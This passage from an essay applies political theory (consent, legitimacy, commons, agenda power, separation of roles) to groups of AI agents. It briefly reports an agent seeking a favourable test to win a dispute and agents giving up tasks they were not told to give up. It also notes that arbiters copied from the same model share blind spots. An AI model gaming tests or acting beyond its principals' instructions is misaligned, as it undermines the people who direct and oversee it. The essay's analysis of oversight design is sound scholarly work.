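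Defenders of the political description can reply that it concerns what the agents do, whether or not they feel anything. Shulman and Bostrom note that we can attribute preferences to a system without assuming that it is conscious, if doing so helps to explain its goal-directed behaviour. An agent has preferences in this sense if it consistently works towards one outcome and changes its plans when something gets in the way. If several such agents need a common decision, propose different ones and treat the result as binding, they meet the definition of politics given at the start.

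The heater and the air conditioner don't meet this condition, because neither can propose a temperature for both to accept. The agents in the language contest did meet it. Their principals took no part in the decision, so they can't have been the only real parties to it. Predicting the outcome would have required knowing what the agents were trying to achieve and who chose the test.

This functional reply convincingly explains how the agents behave, but it leaves open whose consent makes a rule legitimate, so that those in charge have a right to impose it. Hart separated these questions for people. A legal system needs enough people to accept it voluntarily, but they may do so out of self-interest, habit or a wish to do as others do. Others may obey only from fear, and a stable system can oppress them. When agents follow a rule, that is even weaker evidence that it is legitimate, since an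 operator may have trained them to follow it. The operator of a cluster may not need any agent's acceptance, because it can stop the ones that disobey.

If agents have no interests that matter morally, their consent counts only when they have authority to give it for someone else. Suppose the laboratory needs 60 hours and allows its agent to give up as many as 20. The laboratory has a reason to honour a deal that gives up 15 hours, but it can fairly object to one that gives up 40. By this standard, the contest over languages was doubtful, because nothing in the losing agents' instructions told them to give up their tasks. Even the consent of principals may not be enough when a decision affects people who have no agent, such as the laboratory's future patients.

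If some agents have morally important interests, their principals' consent can't fully justify a rule that harms those agents. But if the agents' own consent counted, whoever makes, copies or edits them could manufacture as much of it as they liked. A fair procedure would have to limit that power before seeking the agents' consent.

### What still applies

Some political theory carries over to agents because it never depended on human nature. The theory of the commons requires only that one party's use leaves less for others, and that each user gets all the benefit of taking more but shares the harm with everyone. A job queue jams for this reason whether people or programs send the jobs. But remedies that rely on gossip or shame may not work on agents that can return under a new name, so limits on use would have to apply to principals or to the machines themselves.

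Agenda power exists among agents too. McKelvey's theorem concerns a group's preferences and the order of its votes, so it applies whether or not the voters are conscious. The Rust agent tried to use this power when it looked for a favourable test. Rules about who may propose a test, and when the others may amend it, are therefore as useful for agents as for a parliament.

The case for separating roles also depends little on psychology. Anyone with a stake in a dispute, whether a person or an agent with a task to finish, has a reason to judge it in their own favour. In one experiment, Anthropic asked 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid. A group of agents running Mythos Preview found 266 flaws this way, but the experiment didn't test how well they would have done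 without the arbiter.

Separating roles among people also relies on officeholders making different mistakes, which copies of one model are less likely to do. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same time. An arbiter that is a copy of the agents it supervises may overlook the same things they did, even if it has no stake in the result. Where the agents' principals disagree, the arbiter should therefore run on a different model and answer to somebody other than the parties.
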